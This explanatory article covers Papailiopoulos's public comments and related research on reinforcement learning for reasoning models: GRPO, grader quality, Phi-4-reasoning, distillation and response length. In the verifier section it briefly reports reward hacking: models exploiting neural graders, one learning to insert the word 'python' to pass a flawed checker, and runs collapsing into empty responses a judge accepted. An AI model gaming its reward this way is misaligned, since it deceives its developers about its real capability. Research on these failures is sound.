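# Dimitris Papailiopoulos on reinforcement learning for reasoning models

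## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason, and who is Papailiopoulos?

Dimitris Papailiopoulos is a machine learning researcher who has commented publicly since January 2025 on how reinforcement learning makes language models reason. Microsoft's staff page, *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*, lists him as a Principal Researcher in the AI Frontiers lab at Microsoft Research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists him as the Jay and Cynthia Ihlenfeld Associate Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering, on leave from fall 2025 to spring 2026. He studied at the Technical University of Crete, received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2014, spent two years as a postdoc at Berkeley, and in 2018 co-founded MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems. Some of his research is on how transformers, the neural networks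 behind today's language models, learn. The bibliography *Dimitris S. Papailiopoulos* includes a June 2025 paper on length generalization, which is whether a model that has learned short versions of a task can handle longer ones. He also co-authored the report on Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft reasoning model. He has discussed reinforcement learning mostly in short posts on Bluesky and X, and also in talks and co-authored papers. The papers present their teams' conclusions, which may not match his own view on every point.

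### From base model to reasoning model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently work through problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer.

One way to train a model to reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example responses and adjust the model to reproduce them. When a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the examples, the procedure is called distillation.

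The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no example solutions. The model tries a problem, an automatic check called a verifier tests whether the final answer is correct, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. The model may reason in any way, provided that it puts its answer in a box. A short program extracts the boxed number, compares it with the correct answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests. The training loop samples several answers to each of many questions and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

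SFT can teach a model steps it would never have written on its own, while RLVR can only strengthen something the model has already produced at least once. Much of the argument that followed in 2025 depends on this difference.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started the argument on 20 January 2025 by releasing two models trained in different ways from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that the company trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, skipping SFT. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. It received rewards for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition with integer answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read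 and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to train R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable "cold-start" examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next came a larger round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's AIME scores after the four stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%.

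The finished R1 thus scored less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME, and it did worse on the 2024 Chinese olympiad problems, at 78.8% against 88.1%. The extra stages mainly improved readability and general usefulness. Reinforcement learning also contributed to the jump from 15.6% to 59.0% after SFT on a few thousand examples, because some of those examples were tidied outputs of R1-Zero. The phrase "reinforcement learning alone" needs qualifying too, because R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train that model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a great deal of mathematics and code. This earlier training is one reason researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

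### How GRPO turns grades into learning

Both recipes used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect, and then credits a response for beating the estimate. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same problem and scores each against the others:

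Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes every token of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the model from changing too much at once, the algorithm limits how much a single update can change the probabilities, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

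If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven wrong responses would get about −0.38 each. A correct response therefore gets a larger advantage when the model rarely solves the problem, and a wrong response gets a more negative one when the model nearly always solves it.

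If all eight responses fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Some recipes discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect response.

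Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with a success rate of p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 16 attempts, a group has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer if the success rate is 0.1%, and a 56% chance if it is 5%. A modest rise in the success rate on hard problems can therefore turn thousands of groups with no correct answer into usable ones, which is the argument for a warm start, meaning SFT before reinforcement learning. The Phi-4-reasoning team used a warm start, with a stronger model as the teacher.

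An average score doesn't show how many problems a model almost never solves. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the untrained model has a pass@1 of 72.2% and a pass@4 of 85.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. If it solved every problem 72.2% of the time, its pass@4 would be above 99%. Instead, it almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others, and it learns little from the latter under GRPO.

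### How good does the grader have to be?

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek's release, Papailiopoulos noted in a post that GRPO relies on a verifier with access to the true answers. He suggested that a "weak" grader may suffice, and perhaps even less than that if correct attempts share a fingerprint. He offered no experiment to support this.

It ran against DeepSeek's own practice. Guo and colleagues kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs, a failure known as reward hacking. But there is a simple argument on Papailiopoulos's side. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a grader does not have to be right every time, only more generous to correct answers than to wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi set out the arithmetic. Suppose that a grader wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and wrongly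 rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. If the mistakes are otherwise random, subtracting the group mean cancels the constant part of the error and leaves the true signal multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Its signal is half as strong as a perfect grader's, but it still favors correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that a noisy grader mostly slows training if J is above zero, but that no amount of computing will help if J is zero or below. In its experiments, wrongly accepting answers usually did more damage than wrongly rejecting them.

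Tests with artificial noise support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to write short Python programs. At noise rates up to 20%, the average result stayed within one percentage point of clean training, and at 30% within about two, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Random flips are the least harmful kind of error, however, and a real grader makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

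In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used real language models as graders. One of their experiments is close to what the post proposed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 3,000 hard-to-check mathematics problems, using a grader that saw the problem and the response but no answer key. The scores are averages over five mathematics competitions.

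| Grader, without an answer key | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 35.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the student | 38.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge of this student | 43.41 |

A grader no stronger than the student added 3.6 points, which supports the idea. The Llama model added almost nothing. Although it is several times larger than the student, it is much weaker at math, scoring 3% on the 2024 AIME in the same paper against the student's 45%. The best grader was far stronger than the student and had also been trained on 18,774 of the student's own responses, which GPT-OSS-120B had labeled as right or wrong. The same kind of training did not help the 1.7-billion-parameter grader, and the student's average was 37.79%.

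An answer key still helped the weak grader. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 40.70% when it graded its own answers with the key, about two points more than without it. The key made no visible difference for the trained 32-billion-parameter judge (43.24%). Papailiopoulos was right that GRPO can work without the true answers, but in these runs the grader's ability had to make up for their absence. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that there must be an ability gap between grader and student.

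In another experiment in the paper, the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other objects that can take many equivalent forms. This time every grader had the answer key. The model started from an average of 13.31% across several benchmarks. Training with a rule-based checker raised the average to 16.30%, and training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.80%, but training with a specialized 1.5-billion-parameter grader lowered it to 9.54%. That grader had agreed with human judges on 82.74% of 168 disputed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training.

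The small grader's low agreement with humans doesn't fully explain the harm it did, because the rule-based checker agreed with them on only 5.95% of the same set and still did less harm. (The set consists of cases where the checker and a strong model had disagreed, which puts rule-based programs at a disadvantage.) The direction of the errors is a more likely explanation. In Gupta and Joshi's review, rule-based checkers mostly reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, while language-model graders lean toward accepting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the model a bad attempt, which is worse than wasting a good one by rejecting it. How weak a grader can be and still help also depends on the task. On the problems of the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, the small grader, again with the answer key, raised the average from 35.20% to 37.67%.

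The most favorable result for the post comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026). Its judge is built on the same underlying model as the student and is given no reference answers. After 100 steps of GRPO, the student scored 76.8% on MATH500, against 76.9% for training with the answer key and 72.8% for training on random rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judge and key was −1.75 to +1.50 points. Training with the judge did better on one of the two AIME sets, and training with the key did better on the other. But 100 steps is a short run. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics problems caused 5 of 10 training runs to collapse, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted, and this behavior had set in by about step 170.

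The fingerprint is the most speculative part of the post. One plausible reading is that it means agreement among answers. Correct answers match while wrong ones vary, so the most common answer in a group can replace the answer key. Researchers train models on such majority votes. But reinforcement learning could strengthen the fingerprint even when the answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled case in which the checker for some arithmetic tasks also accepted wrong responses if they contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its pass@1 fell from 85.6% with a clean checker to 0.6%. When a similar flaw gave a reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

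## What did Phi-4-reasoning show about learning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning?

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, critics charged that the company had distilled it from o1, the reasoning model OpenAI launched in 2024. On 25 January 2025 Papailiopoulos called the charge "intellectually vacuous", because other researchers had by then reproduced the effect of reinforcement learning. Their replications weaken the charge, because if a base model can learn to reason from its own graded attempts, distillation from o1 isn't needed to explain R1's abilities. But a developer can use both methods, and no replication could show what was in DeepSeek's training data.

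OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to copy. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert judges that data without the teacher's reasoning would be very hard to train on, but adds that developers do extract the reasoning by using a company's interface in ways the company did not intend.

On 28 January Papailiopoulos estimated that a million reasoning traces, meaning solutions with the steps written out, would cost about $50 million if people wrote them and about $500,000 if a model did. In a comment on R1 that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was most surprised that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning were enough to turn other models into reasoning models. Only about 600,000 of DeepSeek's samples were reasoning problems, which strengthens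 his point. At Papailiopoulos's rates, even 800,000 traces would cost only $400,000 from a model, against $40 million from people. So once one developer has paid for reinforcement learning, others can get much of the result for far less money.

Three months later, Papailiopoulos and his colleagues at Microsoft released a model that had learned first from a stronger model and then through reinforcement learning.

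### Choosing the problems and the teacher

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two 14-billion-parameter models. The team made the first, Phi-4-reasoning, by supervised fine-tuning of Phi-4 on responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. They then trained it briefly with reinforcement learning to make the second, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Papailiopoulos is one of 23 authors and one of the five credited with the reinforcement learning. Seven others handled the data and the supervised fine-tuning.

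Phi-4 could already solve many of the problems the team had collected. To avoid wasting training on these, the team looked for "teachable" prompts at the edge of the model's ability. If a problem had no trusted answer, they used a strong model's most common answer instead and measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4 or GPT-4o, agreed with it. They kept the problems that showed a meaningful gap between the two models. Other language models estimated how many steps each problem needed, and the team favored problems that required several steps of reasoning over those that mainly tested memory. This method relies on agreement among answers when there is no trusted one, much like the fingerprint in Papailiopoulos's January post, but here a wrong majority only leads to a poor choice of problem.

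The team also rewrote some problems to have short answers that a program could check. In their published example, triangle ABC has a point M on side AB and a point N on side BC. Triangles AMC and CNA have equal perimeters, and so do triangles ANB and CMB. The original task is to prove that ABC is isosceles, and the rewritten task is to find AC given that AB = 13 and BC = 10.

The rewritten problem is faulty because its conditions force AB to equal BC. The first pair of perimeters gives AM + MC = CN + NA, and the second reduces to AM + NA = CN + MC, so AM = CN and MC = NA. Triangles AMC and CNA are then congruent, so the angles at A and C are equal and AB = BC. No triangle fits the problem unless M and N are at the corners A and C, so any answer key for it is meaningless. One bad example does not show how common such errors were, and the synthetic problems helped overall, raising scores on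 the 2022–2024 AIME by 3–10% when added to problems from the web.

The finished training set had more than 1.4 million prompts with responses, totaling 8.3 billion tokens. At Papailiopoulos's January rates, that many traces would cost about $70 million if people wrote them and $700,000 if a model generated them. Supervised fine-tuning ran for roughly 16,000 steps of about a million tokens each, which covered the reasoning data more than twice.

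The best learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was ten times higher than the one used to teach Phi-4 to follow instructions. At still higher rates, the model fitted the teacher's text more closely but its benchmark scores stalled or fell, so how closely it imitated the teacher was a poor measure of how well it solved problems. The team could also tune the mathematics and code data mixes separately, then combine them and keep the gains in both subjects.

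The Phi-4-reasoning team also compared teacher models. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini was about as good a teacher as DeepSeek-R1 and used fewer tokens. At high effort, it was a consistently better teacher. Its responses were also longer, so the team doubled the length of text the student could handle, from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The student's own answers became longer and took more compute to generate.

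During SFT, the model learned very early to put its thinking inside the required tags, but its scores on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, kept rising long after that. Meanwhile, its responses became slightly shorter, which Murad and Javaheripi, in *Pushing boundaries of complex reasoning in small language models*, attribute to more efficient and coherent thinking. Abdin and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to reason and not merely copying a format.

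The continued rise and the results on tasks the team had not trained for both rule out format as the whole explanation. The two finished models beat Phi-4 by 30 to 60 points on calendar planning, route planning and a classic logic problem. But SFT did not improve everything. When the researchers asked the model to list books that met some condition, without giving it anything to consult, it found 4.9% of the correct titles, down from 8.2%.

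### What each stage added

For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO and a rule-based grader with access to the correct answers. They used a language model only when the grader could not find a final answer in the response. The experiment therefore did not test Papailiopoulos's suggestion that a weak grader might be enough. The reward also had terms for length and repetition. Each step used 64 problems from a pool of 72,401 math problems, and the model wrote eight responses to each. The released model had trained for 90 steps, or 5,760 problems and 46,080 responses.

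The table gives the average percentage of single answers that were correct. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, Omni-MATH contains more than 4,000 olympiad-level problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Phi-4 | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Teacher (o3-mini, high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 12.9 | 63.1 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 3.8 | 43.8 | 53.6 | 67.5 |
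| Omni-MATH | 31.9 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | 54.7 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 77.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.9 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 68.8 |

SFT supplied 50.2 of the 65.1 points gained on AIME 2025, or 77%, and 40.0 of the 49.8 points gained on HMMT, or 80%. These shares understate reinforcement learning in one respect. Reinforcement learning started from a model that already solved most of the AIME problems, and it removed 40% of the remaining errors in 90 steps. The shares may also depend on the order of the stages. R1-Zero, a far larger model, gained more than 60 points on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning alone. Abdin and colleagues give no result for reinforcement learning applied directly to Phi-4, so it is unclear how much of the SFT gain it could have produced alone.

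The HMMT scores illustrate the case for a warm start. If the model solved every problem of that difficulty at its average rate, a group of eight responses would contain at least one correct answer 27% of the time before SFT and 99% after. The 99% figure is too high because real problems vary in difficulty.

In Analytics India Magazine's *Reinforcement Learning Won Again, This Time With Microsoft*, Harkirat Behl, another of the five credited with this stage, said that reinforcement learning "requires much less data than the SFT training". Behl said this was because it mostly shows a model how to combine skills it already has. The SFT stage did use about 240 times as many prompts, but that comparison makes reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is, since the model has to generate eight long responses to every problem before it can learn from any of them.

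The gains from reinforcement learning were also narrower. The stage included no code, and the LiveCodeBench score fell by 0.7 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote responses about 1.5 times as long as Phi-4-reasoning's. Its accuracy rose by about five points on route planning but did not improve on calendar planning, the logic problem, mazes or maps. In a July 2025 post, Microsoft described reasoning as a "transferable meta-skill" that SFT alone can teach and reinforcement learning can enhance. The results support the claim about SFT well, but the 90 steps of reinforcement learning mainly improved mathematics.

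The 14.9-point gain on AIME 2025 is too large to be explained by random variation between runs. Each year's test set has only 30 problems, and Abdin and colleagues warn that two evaluations of the same model, each averaging five runs, can differ by 5 to 10 points. They therefore averaged 50 runs for AIME 2025. The standard deviation between runs was 6.3 points before reinforcement learning and 4.6 after it, which gives the gain a standard error of about 1.1 points. But more runs don't make the 30 problems more representative, and other researchers have questioned whether the problems were really new to the models. The gain on AIME 2024, from 74.6% to 81.3%, is weaker evidence because it rests on five runs and the team had picked the 90-step model for having the best AIME 2024 score.

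Training for longer brought no further gain. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the model may have been near its ceiling, but they note that they cut off responses at about 31,000 tokens. A response cut off before it reaches an answer gets no credit, even if its approach was promising. The published curves also stop at 125 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The plateau in the Phi experiment may therefore be due as much to the length limit as to the model.

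The model also did better when the team sampled up to 64 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and took the most common answer, which beat the single-answer score of its teacher, o3-mini. Because the student had many attempts and the teacher had one, this doesn't show that the student is better at math. Omni-MATH is a fairer comparison because both models answered once. The student scored two points higher there after SFT alone, which shows that imitating a teacher does not always limit a student to the teacher's score.

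On 30 April 2025, the date on the Phi-4-reasoning technical report, Papailiopoulos posted, "I am afraid to report, RL works". He was joking partly at his own expense, because he had earlier decided not to work on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had worked in a narrower case than the post suggests, on mathematics problems with the correct answers available, for a model already trained on more than a million of o3-mini's responses.

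### Distillation in 2026

The Phi team distilled first and used reinforcement learning second. By 2026 several developers were also distilling after reinforcement learning, with their own models as teachers. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, call the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer first trains several specialists, for example in mathematics, code and the use of software tools, each with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A single general model, the student, then writes its own responses to problems from all these fields. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist by reducing the reverse KL divergence:

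D = Σᵥ s(v) · log( s(v) / t(v) )

s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the student and the teacher give every token the same probability, and large if the student gives a high probability to a token whose probability under the teacher is close to zero.

On-policy distillation combines an advantage of each of the older methods by training the student on its own attempts and correcting them token by token. In the SFT used for Phi-4-reasoning, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In GRPO, it learns from its own attempts, but one reward covers a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

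Lambert and Timbers trace the method to MiMo Flash v2, a January 2026 model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that had about six specialist teachers. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten each, and Nvidia repeated the process with refreshed teachers. One reason for using specialist teachers is that a single run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and tool use eventually improves one ability while weakening another. Separate teams can also train specialists in parallel.

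Other developers kept closer to R1. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, with three specialist runs of reinforcement learning, then SFT on the traces from those runs, and then a final run of reinforcement learning. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with SFT and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, tool use and general ability, with distillation between stages. In such recipes, the teacher gets much of its strength from reinforcement learning and passes it on through distillation. It is therefore hard even to frame the January 2025 dispute, over whether reinforcement learning or distillation explains a model's reasoning, for newer models.

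Distillation from another company's model is still used, mostly at the start. In Lambert's account, it supplies the first SFT data, typically around a million prompts with good responses. The Phi-4-reasoning set is about that size. Developers then go through a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that good prompts are now often harder to get than the responses. Papailiopoulos's January estimate covered only the cost of the traces, not the added expense of the Phi team's work on selecting and rewriting problems.

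Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models, and a smaller, unexpected one often works better. The Phi team got better results from o3-mini at high effort than at medium, but this compared two settings of one model, and R1 and o3-mini at medium effort had worked about equally well as teachers.

Lambert also argues that distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and that the strongest models are too expensive to use as teachers during that stage. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in a data pipeline resembling reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks there were too few samples to have much effect. His argument rests on knowledge of how developers build models, and he has no measurements of how much each stage contributed like those available for Phi-4-reasoning.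 Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where its models are far behind, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, on which US laboratories have a large lead.

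## Why do answers grow longer during reinforcement learning?

Reasoning models usually write longer responses as reinforcement learning goes on. On 22 January 2025, in the first of five linked posts, Papailiopoulos hypothesized that models become wordier because verbose reasoning earns more reward. If a model is right more often when it checks its arithmetic or tries a second method, reinforcement learning makes those habits more common, and they take up tokens. Other researchers argue that much of the growth is a side effect of the training loss, the quantity that each update is meant to reduce. Papailiopoulos's group later produced evidence that bears on both explanations.

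### A reward that depends on length

Abdin and colleagues designed the length terms in Phi-4-reasoning-plus's reward to keep the model concise when it was right and to make it think for longer when it was wrong. A correct response of L tokens scored

R = 0.5 + 0.25 · (1 + cos(πρ)), where ρ = (L − 25,600) / 6,144, kept between 0 and 1

and a wrong response scored

R = −0.5 − 0.25 · (1 + cos(πρ)), where ρ = L / 3,702, capped at 1.

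A correct response scored 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens, 0.75 at 28,672 tokens and 0.5 at the limit of 31,744 tokens. A wrong response scored −1.0 at zero length, −0.75 at 1,851 tokens and −0.5 from 3,702 tokens on, so the reward penalized short wrong answers more than long ones. A response that hit the limit before finishing also scored −0.5. The final reward was this score multiplied by 8/13, minus a smaller penalty for repeated phrases.

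GRPO can turn a small difference in these scores into a large push. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, seven are longer than 3,702 tokens, and one has 1,851. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With these scores, leaving the repetition penalty aside, the short response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Training then pushes the model away from the short response as strongly as it would push the model toward the only correct response in a group of eight.

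But this push stops at 3,702 tokens, and the penalty on correct answers starts only at 25,600. Between those lengths, extra tokens don't change the score. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, report that responses grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps of training with this reward. With an average of 4,000, many responses could have been shorter than 3,702 tokens, so the length terms may have started the growth, but they did not directly reward most of it.

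### Why longer responses can go with both higher and lower accuracy

As training went on, Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote longer responses and scored higher on AIME. Abdin and colleagues describe the correlation as strong and consider the growth desirable, because the model learns to use more computation on a question before answering. This fits the January hypothesis, but wrong responses grew faster than correct ones.

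Shrivastava and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, then compared Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses to the same question, using AIME 2025 questions that the model got right only some of the time. On 72% of these questions, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong.

Both findings can be true because the first compares the model at different points in training and the second compares responses from one finished model. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, with correct answers averaging 8,000 tokens and wrong ones 12,000. After training it reaches 75%, with averages of 11,000 and 20,000. Its average answer length has risen with its accuracy, from 9,600 to 13,250 tokens, but its wrong answers are longer than its correct ones both before and after training.

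Neither correlation shows that length affects accuracy. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy is rising. Among responses to the same question, one may be long because the model made a mistake and kept trying to recover, in which case stopping it earlier would not make the answer correct.

Comparing responses to the same question rules out the possibility that wrong answers are longer only because hard questions produce both errors and long responses. The figures in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) don't rule this out, because they pool all questions. They show that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 6,953 tokens when right on AIME 2024 and 14,576 when wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues also grouped the AIME 2025 questions by difficulty. On hard questions, accuracy for most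 of their models peaked at about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and fell beyond that.

### Learning only from the shorter responses

Abdin and colleagues had suggested in April 2025 that discarding unusually long responses might improve GRPO. In August, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced a method that does this, Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO). It changes GRPO as follows:

1. The model writes 16 or 24 responses to each problem instead of eight.
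2. A program ranks the responses by length, or by reward divided by length, which the team calls token efficiency.
3. The program keeps the top few, at most eight, and sets the advantage of every other response to zero.
4. It calculates the advantages of the kept responses from their own mean and standard deviation, and the model learns only from those.

Ranking responses by length ignores correctness, so a short wrong answer can stay in the group while a long correct one is removed. The reward then distinguishes right from wrong answers among the remaining responses.

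Ranking by token efficiency places long wrong answers above short wrong ones, because wrong answers have negative rewards and dividing a negative number by a larger length brings it closer to zero. Using the accuracy scores above, a correct response of 8,000 tokens earns 0.125 per thousand tokens, a wrong one of 5,000 earns −0.1, and a wrong one of 20,000 earns −0.025. The long wrong response is therefore more likely than the short one to stay in the group, where its negative advantage makes all its tokens less likely. Ranking by length discards long wrong responses, so it doesn't directly train the model against them.

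The team started from Phi-4-reasoning and trained for 100 steps on math problems. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent and average length in thousands of tokens.

| Test | SFT only | GRPO | GFPO, shortest 4 of 24 | GFPO, token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64.2 / 10.9 | 72.4 / 14.8 | 70.3 / 13.0 | 69.5 / 12.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 72.2 / 10.1 | 77.7 / 13.3 | 76.5 / 11.3 | 76.4 / 10.6 |
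| GPQA | 67.0 / 6.6 | 67.5 / 10.7 | 68.1 / 8.3 | 68.5 / 7.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 84.7 / 9.6 | 86.0 / 12.7 | 87.6 / 10.5 | 87.4 / 10.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.7 / 10.3 | 56.7 / 13.9 | 59.2 / 11.8 | 57.0 / 11.0 |

Shrivastava and colleagues report that keeping the shortest 4 of 24 responses cut "length inflation", the length that GRPO added to the SFT model's responses, by 46–71%. They report a cut of 71–85% when responses were selected by token efficiency instead. On AIME 2025, GRPO added 3,900 tokens and the shortest-4 version removed 1,800 of them, or 46%, which made the whole response only 12% shorter.

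Sampling more responses was essential. When the team kept the shortest 6 of 8 responses, length inflation fell by 1.8% on AIME 2025 and rose by 5.5% on Omni-MATH. GFPO therefore uses more computation during training, although shorter responses offset part of the increase. The finished model then uses less computation each time someone runs it.

The team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO, but the AIME sets are so short that a significance test could easily miss a small loss. All nine versions of GFPO scored 1.6 to 3.9 points below GRPO on AIME 2025, which suggests a real loss there. All nine scored above GRPO on GPQA and Omni-MATH. The GRPO model in this comparison was a new run at a higher learning rate, and it scored 72.4% on AIME 2025, well below the 78.0% of the released Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It is unclear whether GFPO would match the stronger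 model.

The team had GPT-4o label each sentence of the AIME 2025 responses to see what GFPO removed. GRPO had lengthened the parts that developed solutions from 6,500 to 8,300 tokens and the parts that checked them from 1,900 to 3,100. Keeping the shortest 8 of 24 responses reduced these to 6,600 and 2,300. In one geometry problem, the GRPO model calculated the area of the same triangle six times, while the token-efficiency model calculated it once.

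### Is the training loss responsible?

The main rival to Papailiopoulos's hypothesis came two months after his post. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length. If response i has advantage Aᵢ and Lᵢ tokens, each token gets a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ. For a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is five times smaller at 10,000 tokens (−0.000058) than at 2,000 (−0.00029). Correct responses get a larger boost per token when they are short. Training thus favors shorter answers among the correct ones and longer answers among the wrong ones, even if the extra words are useless.

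Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. They compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The length bias therefore explains the later growth better than the initial growth, which is still compatible with Papailiopoulos's hypothesis. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses lengthen but accuracy does not improve.

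Fatemi and colleagues also attribute the growth to the loss, but they reject this account because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. They argue that in GRPO, a negative advantage also lowers the probability of the token that ends a response, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. Liu and colleagues' results count against the objection, since wrong answers did become shorter under Dr. GRPO. But Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

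Fatemi and colleagues' most striking experiment used PPO, GRPO's predecessor. They trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, so that every response earned −0.5. The responses grew longer anyway. No long answer had ever earned more than a short one, so the model could not have discovered that verbosity pays. For a response of T tokens, they show that the average PPO loss is roughly proportional to

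−R / (T · (1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the reward the second network expected, and λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back from the end the credit or blame spreads. If R is −0.5, this comes to 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so a longer failure has a smaller loss.

The result does not carry over directly to GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of responses with equal rewards. In Fatemi and colleagues' GRPO run on unsolvable problems, the shortest responses became much shorter instead. The Phi reward, however, scored short wrong answers lower than long ones, which could again favor longer answers on problems the model never solved.

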